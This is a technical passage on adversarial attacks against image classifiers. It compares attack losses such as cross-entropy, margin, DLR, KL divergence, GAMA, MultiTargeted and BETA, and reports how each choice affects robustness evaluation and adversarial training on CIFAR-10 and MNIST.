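Cross-entropy can put perturbations in the wrong order because it depends only on the probability of the correct class. Whether the prediction is right also depends on how the other classes share the remainder. Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two probability vectors, which for $K=10$ classes can be written as follows, with the first class correct:

| Probabilities | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
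|---|---|---|
| 0.11, 0.09, then 0.10 for each of the other eight | correct | 2.21 |
| 0.49, 0.51, then 0 for each of the other eight | wrong | 0.71 |

An attack that could reach only these two outputs and maximised cross-entropy would choose the first and miss the misclassification.

In the general form of the example, the correct class has a probability just above $1/K$ in the first vector, so its loss grows without limit as the number of classes grows. For a fixed number of classes, however, the loss of a correct prediction has a ceiling, and two thresholds show which values of cross-entropy are ambiguous:

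- If the loss is below $\ln 2$, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the prediction is correct.
- If the loss is above $\ln K$, the correct class has a probability below $1/K$. The $K$ probabilities average $1/K$, so some other class must lie above that average, and the prediction is wrong.

When the loss is between the thresholds, the example may or may not be misclassified. The correct class still has the highest probability if the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other classes, but not if one of them gets all of it. This range is 0.69 to 2.30 for ten classes and 0.69 to 4.61 for a hundred.

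An exact maximiser of cross-entropy can therefore miss a misclassification only if the highest loss in the allowed set lies within this range. If the highest loss is above the range, the maximiser is itself misclassified, and if it is below, the allowed set contains no misclassification.

The same reasoning limits how large the margin of a missed misclassification can be. A perturbation with margin loss $M$ has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln(1+e^M)$, which exceeds $\ln K$ when $M > \ln(K-1)$. With ten classes, an attack that exactly maximises cross-entropy therefore always finds some misclassification if there is one in which the strongest wrong logit exceeds the correct one by more than 2.20.

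With two classes, both thresholds equal $\ln 2$ and the range is empty. Cross-entropy, reflected cross-entropy and the margin loss are all strictly decreasing functions of the signed score, so the perturbation with the lowest score maximises all three. Reflecting the loss therefore cannot change the result of an exact attack in the binary setting that Mianjy and Arora analyse. It can change how quickly a gradient-based attack finds that perturbation, and their convergence theorem depends on this.

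### Three-class examples

Mianjy and Arora also construct a problem in which the ranking does go wrong. The input is the vector (3, 2, 1), and the classifier uses these three numbers directly as logits, so it predicts the first class, which is correct. The attack may change each number by less than 0.51, and the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most 0.7078. Two perturbations of almost the same length compare as follows:

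| Perturbation | Resulting logits | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.501, 0.5, 0) | (2.499, 2.5, 1) | wrong | 0.799 |
| (−0.509, 0.472, 0.138) | (2.491, 2.472, 1.138) | correct | 0.806 |

The second perturbation uses part of its length to raise the third logit. The third class cannot become the predicted label, but raising any wrong logit lowers the correct class's probability and so increases cross-entropy. The second logit then falls just short of the first. No label-changing perturbation in the allowed set has a loss above 0.804, so even an exact maximiser of cross-entropy fails to find one.

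To compare the two losses, Mianjy and Arora evaluated 512 million perturbations on an 800 × 800 × 800 grid. They ranked them by each loss and counted how many of the top 10, 100 and 1,000 changed the label. Ranking by the reflected loss put far more label-changing perturbations near the top than ranking by cross-entropy did.

This is an extreme test because misclassifications are barely possible within the radius. No allowed perturbation puts the second logit more than 0.001 ahead of the first. The result also depends on how the reflected loss is extended to three classes, since Mianjy and Arora have defined it only for two at that point in the paper. For their later CIFAR-10 experiments, they use the log-probability of the strongest wrong class. This is also a lower bound on the 0-1 error, but it misranks perturbations in this problem too. The perturbation (−0.481, 0.509, −0.097) scores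 −0.7933 and leaves the prediction correct, while no perturbation that changes the predicted label scores above −0.7946.

Robey and colleagues give a less delicate example. A linear classifier maps an input $(x_1, x_2)$ to the logits $(-x_2, -x_1, x_1)$. At the input $(0,-1)$ the logits are $(1, 0, 0)$, and the first class is correct. The attack may add any perturbation $(a,b)$ of Euclidean length at most 0.8, which changes the logits to $(1-b,\,-a,\,a)$.

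Raising $b$ lowers the correct logit. Changing $a$ raises one rival logit and lowers the other by the same amount, so for small changes the two effects on cross-entropy nearly cancel. Cross-entropy is therefore highest when the attack uses its whole budget on $b$. The logits become (0.2, 0, 0), with a loss of 0.97, and the prediction is still correct. Splitting the budget equally, with $a$ and $b$ both about 0.566, gives logits of (0.43, −0.57, 0.57). The third class's logit is then 0.13 higher than the correct one, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.92. Maximising the margin loss finds this perturbation.

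These examples prove that the failure is possible but not how often it occurs in trained networks. For it to occur, the attack must have a choice between a perturbation that spreads probability over several wrong classes and one that concentrates it on a single wrong class, and the probabilities must fall in the ambiguous range.

### The effect of logit scale

Multiplying all the logits by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the same perturbations cause misclassifications. However, cross-entropy now ranks the two perturbations of (3, 2, 1) correctly, with a loss of 0.698 for the one that changes the label and 0.603 for the other. This is because the third class has become so improbable that raising its logit barely increases the loss.

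If the logits are multiplied by $c$, an attack that maximises cross-entropy exactly can miss only misclassifications whose margin, measured in the original logits, is at most $\ln(K-1)/c$, so larger logits help it. As $c$ grows, cross-entropy divided by $c$ approaches the margin loss where the prediction is wrong and zero where it is right. A gradient-based attack starts from a correctly classified image, where this scaled loss is becoming flat, so it may not be able to move at all.

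### Vanishing gradients

Croce and Hein explain the flatness with the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image:

$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is confident and correct, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the coefficients are close to zero. For the logits (3, 2, 1), $p_y$ is 0.665 and the first coefficient is −0.335. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes $p_y$ to 0.99995 and the coefficient to −0.000045. The gradients of the logits grow tenfold, but the contribution of the correct class is still more than 700 times smaller.

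Rounding can stop PGD with sign steps, although in exact arithmetic the attack would be unaffected, because shrinking a gradient does not change its signs. In 16-bit arithmetic, 0.99995 rounds to 1 and the coefficient $p_y-1$ becomes exactly zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same happens once the correct logit leads by about 17. The small probabilities of the other classes can survive beyond that point, so for a while the gradient still raises the other logits but no longer lowers the correct one. With a lead of roughly 100, those probabilities also underflow, which means they become too small to store and turn into zero. The attack then stops because the whole gradient is zero and the sign of zero is zero.

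Croce and Hein tested how the scale of the logits affects the attack on a CIFAR-10 network published by Atzmon and colleagues. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which does not change any prediction. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value and the attack was ineffective, so the network looked robust. Dividing the logits was enough to give a lower and much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

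*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for targeted attacks, which try to produce one particular wrong class. The gradient of the target class's cross-entropy tends to zero as the network becomes confident in that class, and the paper notes that taking the gradient's sign does not help once it has underflowed to zero. A targeted attack has already succeeded by then, so the zero gradient only prevents it from making the wrong prediction more confident. An untargeted attack, which raises the cross-entropy of the correct class, encounters the zero gradient at its starting point.

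The two-class case isolates the gradient problem, since all the losses there have the same maximisers. The gradients of cross-entropy and reflected cross-entropy point in the same direction and differ only in length. The reflected one is longer by a factor of $e^s$, or about 55 at a signed score of 4. Mianjy and Arora trained ordinary two-layer networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, then attacked them with both losses. The basic iterative method (BIM) in their comparison takes several small FGSM steps. They averaged the error rates over ten runs:

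| Attack | Error with cross-entropy | Error with reflected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| BIM | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| PGD, $\ell_\infty$ bound | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| PGD, Euclidean bound | 0.3% | 25.6% |

The choice of loss made no difference for FGSM and BIM, which use only the signs of the gradient. PGD in Mianjy and Arora's formulation steps along the gradient itself, so a tiny gradient produces a tiny step. The large gap in the last two rows is therefore consistent with cross-entropy making PGD's steps too short, and it cannot come from cross-entropy having the wrong maximiser.

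Standard software averages the loss over a batch of images, which shrinks gradients further by dividing each image's gradient by the batch size. *Generating Adversarial Samples in Mini-Batches May Be Detrimental To Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes weaker attacks in larger batches to this averaging, and uses 16-bit runs to test the connection with vanishing gradients. Summing the losses instead avoids the division and requires no extra computation.

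A more general remedy is to rescale the logits before computing cross-entropy. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures the numerical error in the most important term of the gradient relative to the size of that term. This relative error reaches 1 when the term underflows to zero. The paper's loss divides the logits by the gap between the two largest, treating that gap as a constant, then multiplies them by a factor chosen to minimise the worst-case relative error. An earlier version fixed the factor at 1. With that setting, an image whose correct logit leads by 20 has its logits divided by 20, which restores a usable gradient. Near the boundary between two classes, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the logits by 10, which makes cross-entropy behave more like the margin loss.

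## Which losses can the attack maximise instead?

An attack can maximise any function of the logits, and the choice determines which logits it tries to raise or lower. By the chain rule, the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L_{\text{attack}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial z_i}\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

The network determines the logit gradients $\nabla_x z_i$, and the loss determines only their coefficients. The attack pushes a logit up if its coefficient is positive and down if it is negative. The table gives the coefficients on a clean image with logits (3, 2, 1), where the first class is correct. The last column gives the number of gradient computations per image for a ten-step attack on a ten-class problem.

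| Attack loss | Coefficients | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090) | 10 |
| Margin | (−1, 1, 0) | 10 |
| Difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) | (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25) | 10 |
| Targeted margin, third class | (−1, 0, 1) | 10, or 90 to target all nine wrong classes |
| KL divergence from the clean prediction | (0, 0, 0) | 10 |
| GAMA, margin part only | (−0.385, 0.348, 0.038) | 10 |

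Cross-entropy puts more than a quarter of its upward push on the third class, even though the second class is closer to overtaking the correct one. The alternative losses differ mainly in how they treat the wrong classes.

### The margin loss and DLR

Maximising the margin loss, $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$, raises the strongest wrong logit and lowers the correct one. The loss does not depend on the other logits. Its gradient with respect to the logits also does not depend on how confident the network is. For logits of (30, 20, 10), with the first class correct, this gradient is (−1, 1, 0), while that of cross-entropy is almost zero.

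The value of the margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient. Their difference-of-logits ratio removes this dependence by dividing by another gap between logits:

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive when it is wrong, so an exact maximiser finds a misclassification whenever one exists. For the logits (3, 2, 1) the loss equals −1/2, and multiplying the logits by 10 leaves it unchanged. The coefficients on the logit gradients become ten times smaller, but the logit gradients become ten times larger, so the gradient of the loss with respect to the image stays the same.

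When the prediction is correct, the coefficients on the three largest logits are

$$\left(-\frac{z_{\pi_2}-z_{\pi_3}}{D^2},\ \ \frac{1}{D},\ \ -\frac{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2}}{D^2}\right), \qquad D = z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}.$$

DLR therefore pushes the third logit down, whereas cross-entropy pushes it up. This concentrates the attack on one rival, but when the two strongest rivals tie, the coefficient on the correct logit is zero. For example, if the logits are (3, 1, 1), lowering the correct one from 3 to 1.1 would bring the image close to misclassification, yet DLR would stay at −1.

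Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness, using their version of PGD with automatic step sizes. The average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR, so the two margin-based losses gave stronger attacks. On individual networks, robust accuracy was up to 21 points higher with the margin loss than with DLR, and at most 5 points lower.

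These averages include defences with severe gradient masking. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but 0.00% under a targeted form of DLR. For the network from Mądry's group, the accuracies under the same two attacks were 44.75% and 44.28%. The choice of loss can determine whether a test exposes a broken defence, but makes little difference on a network without masking.

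The choice of attack loss can also reverse a comparison between training methods. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tests a method that gives more weight to training images that PGD fools easily. On a ResNet-18, the method had higher robust accuracy than standard adversarial training under a cross-entropy PGD attack (56.29% against 51.16%) but lower under a margin attack (45.77% against 49.74%).

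### Why the likeliest wrong class can be the wrong target

Maximising the margin loss always pushes the input towards the wrong class that currently has the highest score. That class may be unable to overtake the correct one anywhere in the allowed set, while another wrong class with a lower score could.

Suppose the attack can change a single number $d$ between −1 and 1. Class A is correct, and the margins of the other two classes over A are

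$$z_B - z_A = -0.4 + 0.3d, \qquad z_C - z_A = -0.6 - 0.7d.$$

On the clean image, where $d=0$, class B scores closer to class A than class C does. An attack that targets only B moves to $d=1$, where B still scores 0.1 below A. The attack therefore fails from every starting point, even though C scores 0.1 above A at $d=-1$.

An attack on the margin loss can switch targets, but only if it starts in the right place. The two lines cross at $d=-0.2$, and the larger of them rises in both directions from there. With small steps, an attack that starts to the right of the crossing ends at $d=1$ and fails. This happens for 60% of uniformly random starts, so two independent runs both fail 36% of the time. Attacking B and C separately always succeeds.

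The example adapts one by Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*. In their version, half of the starting points fail. They also measured how often such failures occur in random linear classifiers with one input and three classes. Over a million trials, running PGD twice on the margin loss found a misclassification in 96.16% of the cases where one existed. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, the success rate fell to 92.39%.

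### One attack for each wrong class

Gowal and colleagues' remedy, MultiTargeted, runs a separate attack for each wrong class $t$ to maximise $z_t - z_y$. For a linear classifier, this function is linear in the image, so it has no false peaks where the attack could stop. They prove that, for such a classifier, one run per wrong class finds the optimal perturbation if the allowed set is convex. They expect the method to work well on deep networks that behave almost linearly near each image, but they also construct cases with non-convex sets in which ordinary PGD is more likely to succeed.

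Their experimental results are consistent with this. They gave MultiTargeted and a tuned version of ordinary PGD the same number of gradient computations. On CIFAR-10, MultiTargeted reduced the accuracy of a network from Mądry's group to 44.05%, compared with 44.51% for PGD. For a TRADES network, the figures were 53.07% and 53.70%. On MNIST, where the network from Mądry's group was much less linear, PGD was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to extra random restarts, which help on an irregular loss surface.

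The attack needs one run per wrong class, so a ten-step attack takes 90 gradient computations per image for ten classes, 990 for a hundred and 9,990 for a thousand. Attacking only the highest-scoring wrong classes reduces computation but can miss the only reachable class, as in the example above. Gowal and colleagues found that, on three of four CIFAR-10 networks, two targets were enough to clearly outperform ordinary PGD with the same computation.

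DLR also has a targeted form, which replaces the strongest wrong logit with that of the target class $t$:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = -\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

The denominator has to change because the original one would make the loss exactly −1 whenever the prediction was correct and the target ranked third. Croce and Hein found targeted DLR stronger than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a large dataset of photographs. The comparison somewhat favours the targeted form, which was run nine times per image, while the untargeted form was run five times.

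### BETA

BETA, the best-targeted attack of Robey and colleagues, uses the same targeted margins as MultiTargeted. They designed it for training as well as testing. For an image $x$ with correct class $y$, it works as follows:

1. Choose a starting perturbation $\delta_j$ for each wrong class $j$.
2. For a fixed number of steps, move each $\delta_j$ to increase $z_j(x+\delta_j)-z_y(x+\delta_j)$, and project it back into the allowed set $S$ after each step.
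3. Compare the final margins and return the perturbation with the largest one.

The first two steps can treat each class separately because the order of two maximisations does not matter:

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \max_{j\neq y}\,(z_j - z_y) \;=\; \max_{j\neq y}\ \max_{\delta\in S}\,(z_j - z_y)$$

If the attack finds the exact maximum for every class, the perturbation it returns maximises the margin loss over $S$. That loss is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, so the same perturbation also maximises the 0-1 error, without the attack having to differentiate it.

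A finite number of gradient steps does not provide this guarantee, because the margin of a single target can have several peaks in a deep network. If one peak has a margin of −0.1 and another has 0.3, an attack that climbs the lower one returns a correctly classified image even though a misclassified one exists. Robey and colleagues point out that their result for BETA holds for any classifier, while the theorem for MultiTargeted covers only linear ones. But their result describes what an exact maximiser would achieve, whereas the theorem describes what gradient steps can reach.

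The two attacks also differ slightly in that MultiTargeted stores any misclassification it finds along the way, whereas BETA as published compares only the final perturbations.

### BETA as a test attack

Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks on a public leaderboard, with 30 steps per class and one start. Robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under BETA on all nine, but only by 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points. On a test set of 10,000 images, AutoAttack therefore succeeded on 3 to 17 more images than BETA.

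BETA needs much less computation for this result:

- BETA attacks nine wrong classes for 30 steps each, which takes 270 gradient computations per image.
- AutoAttack runs one cross-entropy attack, nine targeted DLR attacks and nine attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation. With 100 steps each, they take up to 1,900 gradient steps, and the random search adds up to 5,000 evaluations without gradients.

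This count follows Croce and Hein's detailed description of AutoAttack. In their introduction, they instead give five restarts for each gradient-based attack, as do Robey and colleagues. When timed, BETA ran 5.11 times faster than AutoAttack on average.

The saving is not specific to BETA's loss. Robey and colleagues also ran the targeted DLR attack for 30 steps with automatic step sizes, and it was slightly stronger than BETA on eight of the nine networks and equally strong on the ninth. Attacking each wrong class separately may therefore matter more than whether the margin is rescaled.

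The tests on the nine networks also do not show whether BETA could replace AutoAttack on networks with gradient masking. On one such defence tested by Croce and Hein, targeted DLR left 32.34% robust accuracy, but random search without gradients reduced it to 20.44%. BETA relies only on gradients, so it could miss the same weaknesses.

A shorter version of BETA, with ten steps, gave less consistent results. Robey and colleagues compared it with forty-step PGD on a ResNet-18 trained with PGD-10. When they stopped training early, BETA reduced accuracy to 43.64% and PGD reduced it to 45.91%. At the end of training, BETA was the weaker attack, reducing accuracy to 40.21%, compared with 39.45% for PGD. In both cases, BETA used 90 gradient computations per image and PGD used 40.

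### KL divergence from the clean prediction

The losses so far compare the correct class with the other classes. An attack can instead ignore the label and maximise the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, where $p$ and $q$ are the predicted probabilities on the clean and perturbed images. The coefficient on logit $i$ is $q_i-p_i$, which is the cross-entropy coefficient with the clean prediction in place of the label. Computing $p$ takes one extra forward pass per image.

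On the clean image $q=p$, so every coefficient is zero and the attack needs a random start to move. If the start changes the logits from (3, 2, 1) to (2.9, 2.1, 1), the coefficients become (−0.040, 0.036, 0.004), and the attack lowers the correct logit. The coefficients are small, but PGD with sign steps still moves by its full step size.

If the network already misclassifies the clean image, an attack that ignores the label may correct the mistake. Suppose the clean logits are (2, 3, 1), with the first class correct, and a random start changes them to (2.1, 2.9, 1). The coefficients are now (0.036, −0.040, 0.004), so the attack raises the logit of the correct class and lowers that of the wrongly predicted class.

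The attack can also go in the wrong direction on a correctly classified image. If the random start changes the logits from (3, 2, 1) to (3.1, 1.9, 1), the coefficient on the correct logit is positive, and the next step makes the network more confident in the right answer. Even an exact maximiser may prefer a more confident right answer to a misclassification. With clean probabilities of (0.665, 0.245, 0.090), a perturbed output of (0.999, 0.0005, 0.0005) has a divergence of 1.71, while a misclassification with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) has a divergence of only 0.53. The problem is much smaller when the clean prediction is already nearly certain, because the wrong classes then have little weight in the divergence.

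### GAMA

The guided adversarial margin attack (GAMA) combines a margin with the distance from the clean output. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, define its loss in terms of probabilities instead of logits:

$$L_{\text{GAMA}} = \max_{j\neq y} q_j - q_y + \lambda\,\|q-p\|_2^2$$

The weight $\lambda$ starts at 50 and falls linearly to zero over the first 25 of 100 steps, after which the attack maximises the margin alone. The purpose of the added term is to smooth the loss at the start, when an ordinary attack might commit itself to the wrong class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

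$$2\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{K}(q_i-p_i)\,\nabla_x q_i.$$

A class whose probability has already changed a lot receives more weight in the next step. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this to momentum, which keeps an optimiser moving in its previous direction.

At $\lambda=50$ the added term can outweigh the margin. If the clean logits are (3, 2, 1) and the current ones are (2.9, 2.1, 1), the added term's coefficient on the correct logit is −1.59 and the margin's is −0.41. If the current logits are instead (3.1, 1.9, 1), the coefficients are +1.29 and −0.36, so the attack initially makes the network more confident. The margin may reverse this later as $\lambda$ decays.

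Sriramanan and colleagues define the added term in two ways, and the choice affects the attack's first step. The attack starts by changing every pixel value by either $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. In their formula, the term measures the distance from the output on the clean image, but in their pseudocode it measures the distance from the output at this noisy starting point. The pseudocode's term therefore has a zero gradient in the first step, as the KL attack does without a random start.

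Using probabilities also reintroduces the vanishing gradient. For logits of (30, 20, 10), the gradient of the margin part of the loss with respect to the correct logit is only −0.00009, compared with −1 for the ordinary margin loss.

Sriramanan and colleagues attacked a TRADES network on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=0.031$ to separate the effects of these choices. The table gives robust accuracy after a single run, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The Frank-Wolfe version moves the perturbation part of the way towards one corner of the allowed box, chosen by the signs of the gradient, instead of taking the usual PGD step.

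| Attack | 100 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 55.61% | 56.70% |
| PGD, margin of logits | 54.19% | 55.04% |
| PGD, margin of probabilities | 53.94% | 54.87% |
| GAMA with PGD | 53.29% | 54.95% |
| GAMA with Frank-Wolfe | 53.38% | 54.27% |

With 100 steps, replacing cross-entropy with the margin of the logits accounts for 1.42 of the 2.32 points of total improvement. GAMA with PGD came within 0.11 points of AutoAttack's 53.18% on this network, using only 100 gradient computations per image.

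The ten-step results matter more for adversarial training, where 100 steps per image are rarely practical. With ten steps, PGD was slightly stronger on the margin of probabilities alone than with the added term. The Frank-Wolfe version was the strongest ten-step attack, but the comparison doesn't include Frank-Wolfe on the margin alone, so its advantage may come from the different update step rather than the loss.

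## What happens when only the attack loss changes?

An attack loss that finds more misclassifications in a trained network will not necessarily produce a more robust network when used in training, because the weights adapt to the attack as they train. This can be tested by training several networks with the same loss for the weights but different attack losses, then attacking them all in the same way.

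### Six pairs of losses

Gowal and colleagues tested three attack losses with each of two training losses on CIFAR-10. Their ten-step attack maximised cross-entropy, the KL divergence from the clean prediction, or the margin loss. Uesato and colleagues had found earlier that the margin loss makes attacks converge faster. The training loss was either cross-entropy on the perturbed image or the TRADES loss, which is cross-entropy on the clean image plus a KL penalty for changed predictions. Every network was a wide ResNet with 28 layers and 36 million weights. They trained each pair of losses once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra images labelled by a separate classifier.

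They then tested every network with two attacks. The weaker attack was forty-step PGD on the margin loss. The stronger attack combined two versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, one on cross-entropy and one on DLR, and a 200-step MultiTargeted attack that started from ten random points. Columns marked "extra" are for training with extra images, and the others are for CIFAR-10 alone.

| Training loss | Attack loss | Clean | Clean (extra) | Weaker test | Weaker test (extra) | Stronger test | Stronger test (extra) |
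|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 90.93% | 53.87% | 61.46% | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| Cross-entropy | KL | 88.21% | 91.86% | 50.67% | 59.49% | 48.53% | 56.89% |
| Cross-entropy | Margin | 85.12% | 90.01% | 54.72% | 61.53% | 48.79% | 55.18% |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01% | 89.12% | 54.19% | 61.25% | 52.76% | 58.98% |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74% | 88.36% | 53.85% | 61.11% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
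| TRADES | Margin | 81.60% | 86.88% | 54.47% | 61.37% | 51.28% | 57.82% |

The first row shows the shared loss of standard adversarial training. Under the stronger test, it beat both alternatives by 1.5 to 3.2 points. Repeats of this baseline varied by only about a quarter of a point, with or without extra images, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The baseline figures are averages over ten runs, while for every other pair Gowal and colleagues trained two networks and kept the one that did better on validation images. If anything, this difference favours the alternatives.

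In TRADES, the perturbation affects only the KL penalty, so the shared attack loss is KL. Replacing it with cross-entropy raised robust accuracy by 0.85 points without extra images but lowered it by 0.47 points with them. Across both data settings, a separate attack loss did better than the shared one under the stronger test in only one of the table's eight comparisons. Gowal and colleagues used the original TRADES attack for the larger networks that set new records.

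The one gain is also no larger than ordinary tuning can achieve with a shared loss. Raising the training bound from 8/255 to 9.6/255 increased the robust accuracy of standard adversarial training from 50.80% to 51.81%. Averaging the weights over the course of training added 1.41 points.

Using the KL attack with cross-entropy training raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points and lowered robust accuracy by 2.3. This is the expected result of a weaker training attack. When the KL attack changes a misclassified image so that the network classifies it correctly, the network trains on an easier image than the clean one.

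### Gradient masking from the margin attack

The networks trained with the margin attack were the most robust in the weaker test for both training losses and both data settings. In the stronger test, they always did worse than networks trained with the cross-entropy attack. Someone who ran only the weaker test would therefore have drawn the opposite conclusion about which attack loss to use.

With cross-entropy as the training loss, the accuracy of the network trained with the margin attack fell 5.93 points from the weaker to the stronger test, compared with 3.07 points for the network trained with the cross-entropy attack. With extra images, the drops were 6.35 and 3.05 points. The drops were smaller with TRADES as the training loss, at 3.19 and 1.43 points without extra images and 3.55 and 2.27 points with them. Gowal and colleagues interpret the larger drops as gradient masking.

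Training can lower the loss on perturbed images by making the network robust to all allowed perturbations, or by changing the loss surface so that this particular attack ends at a harmless one. The margin attack may make the second outcome more likely because it targets only the highest-scoring wrong class, and training can put a harmless class in that position. Cross-entropy depends less on which wrong class ranks first. MultiTargeted would still find the misclassifications that the training attack missed. This explanation fits the results, but Gowal and colleagues did not test it.

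The masking was only partial. The stronger test used only gradient-based attacks, and these still caused misclassifications in the margin-trained networks once they had more steps, more starting points and separate targets. Gowal and colleagues may have added to the problem by how they chose checkpoints (saved versions of the weights from different points in training). They kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under forty-step PGD on validation images, which can favour a masked network over a truly robust one. They stress that early stopping needs strong attacks.

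### A margin attack in calibrated adversarial training

One experiment points the other way. Huang, Menkovski and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrated Adversarial Training*, start from the concern that some allowed perturbations change what an image shows, which makes its label wrong. Their method weakens such perturbations before the network trains on them:

1. PGD finds a perturbation $\delta$ that maximises the attack loss.
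2. A small second network takes the image and the perturbation and outputs a mask $M$, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel value.
3. The optimiser updates the classifier on $x + M \odot \delta$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two arrays value by value.

The training loss resembles TRADES. It adds a KL penalty, weighted by $1-p_y$, to the cross-entropy on the clean image, so that images with an uncertain or wrong prediction count more. A setting $\beta_1$ controls how strongly the mask protects the original class. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.3 increased clean accuracy from 84.1% to 88.0% on a PreActResNet-18 and reduced accuracy under twenty-step PGD from 55.6% to 51.1%.

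With this training loss fixed, Huang and colleagues compared attacks on cross-entropy, KL divergence and the margin loss. Training with the KL attack gave lower robust accuracy than training with either of the other two at both settings of $\beta_1$ that they plotted. The training penalty here also uses KL, so the attack worked better when its loss differed from the penalty. This agrees with what Gowal and colleagues found for TRADES without extra images. However, Huang and colleagues measured robust accuracy only with ten-step PGD, which is a weak test.

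For cross-entropy and the margin loss, Huang and colleagues also report more thorough tests, with five training runs for each. The results with $\beta_1=0.05$ were:

| Network | Attack loss | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | Margin attack | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Cross-entropy | 84.1% | 55.6% | 54.9% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
| PreActResNet-18 | Margin | 84.2% | 55.3% | 54.5% | 51.3% | 56.3% |
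| WideResNet-34-10 | Cross-entropy | 86.6% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 53.9% | 59.1% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Margin | 86.4% | 59.7% | 58.7% | 56.0% | 60.9% |

The choice of attack loss made little difference on the smaller network. On the larger one, training with the margin attack raised robust accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points and barely changed clean accuracy. The spread between runs was at most 0.6 points for any of these robust accuracies. With $\beta_1=0.1$, the advantage on the larger network was 0.7 to 1.6 points. With $\beta_1=0.3$, the margin attack gave robust accuracy that was 1.0 point higher under the margin test but 0.7 points lower under PGD-100.

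The random search, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It fooled the networks less often than PGD did, so they show no sign of severe gradient masking. (The paper's tables show this result, but its text states the reverse.) But Huang and colleagues did not run a long attack on each wrong class, the test that exposed the weakness in Gowal and colleagues' margin-trained networks. The margin test they did run is untargeted and takes 30 steps, so it resembles Gowal and colleagues' weaker test. The two-point gain on the larger network could shrink or reverse under a stronger attack.

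### Reflected cross-entropy on two digits

Mianjy and Arora also used both versions of cross-entropy as attack losses in training, again on the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They always trained the weights to minimise ordinary cross-entropy. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and trained for 20 passes through the data. The perturbation bound was 0.1 per pixel value or 2 in Euclidean length. The error rates below are averages over ten runs.

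| Attack during training | $\ell_\infty$ PGD test, reflected | Euclidean PGD test, cross-entropy | Euclidean PGD test, reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 0.3% | 25.6% |
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD, cross-entropy | 0.5% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ PGD, reflected | 0.4% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Euclidean PGD, cross-entropy | 2.4% | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Euclidean PGD, reflected | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

With the Euclidean training attack, reflecting the loss cut the error under the strongest Euclidean test from 3.4% to 0.8%, or from about 72 test images to 17. With the $\ell_\infty$ training attack, it reduced the error under the matching test by only about two images.

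The likely reason is again the length of the gradient, which sets the length of each step in Mianjy and Arora's PGD but has no effect on FGSM. At a signed score of 8, the gradient of cross-entropy is the gradient of the score multiplied by 0.0003, while for the reflected loss the factor is 0.9997.

The step size starts at 10 and falls to a fifth of its value every ten steps, so the steps add up to at most 125. If the gradient of the score has length 1, an attack on cross-entropy moves about 0.04 in total, however many steps it takes. The bound allows a distance of 2, which an attack on the reflected loss can cover in one step.

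This benefit may not require a second loss. Many versions of Euclidean PGD divide the gradient by its length before each step, which would make the two attacks identical in the two-class case. Mianjy and Arora do not report such a version, so their experiment shows that training benefits from an attack that moves far enough, but not that the attack needs its own loss.

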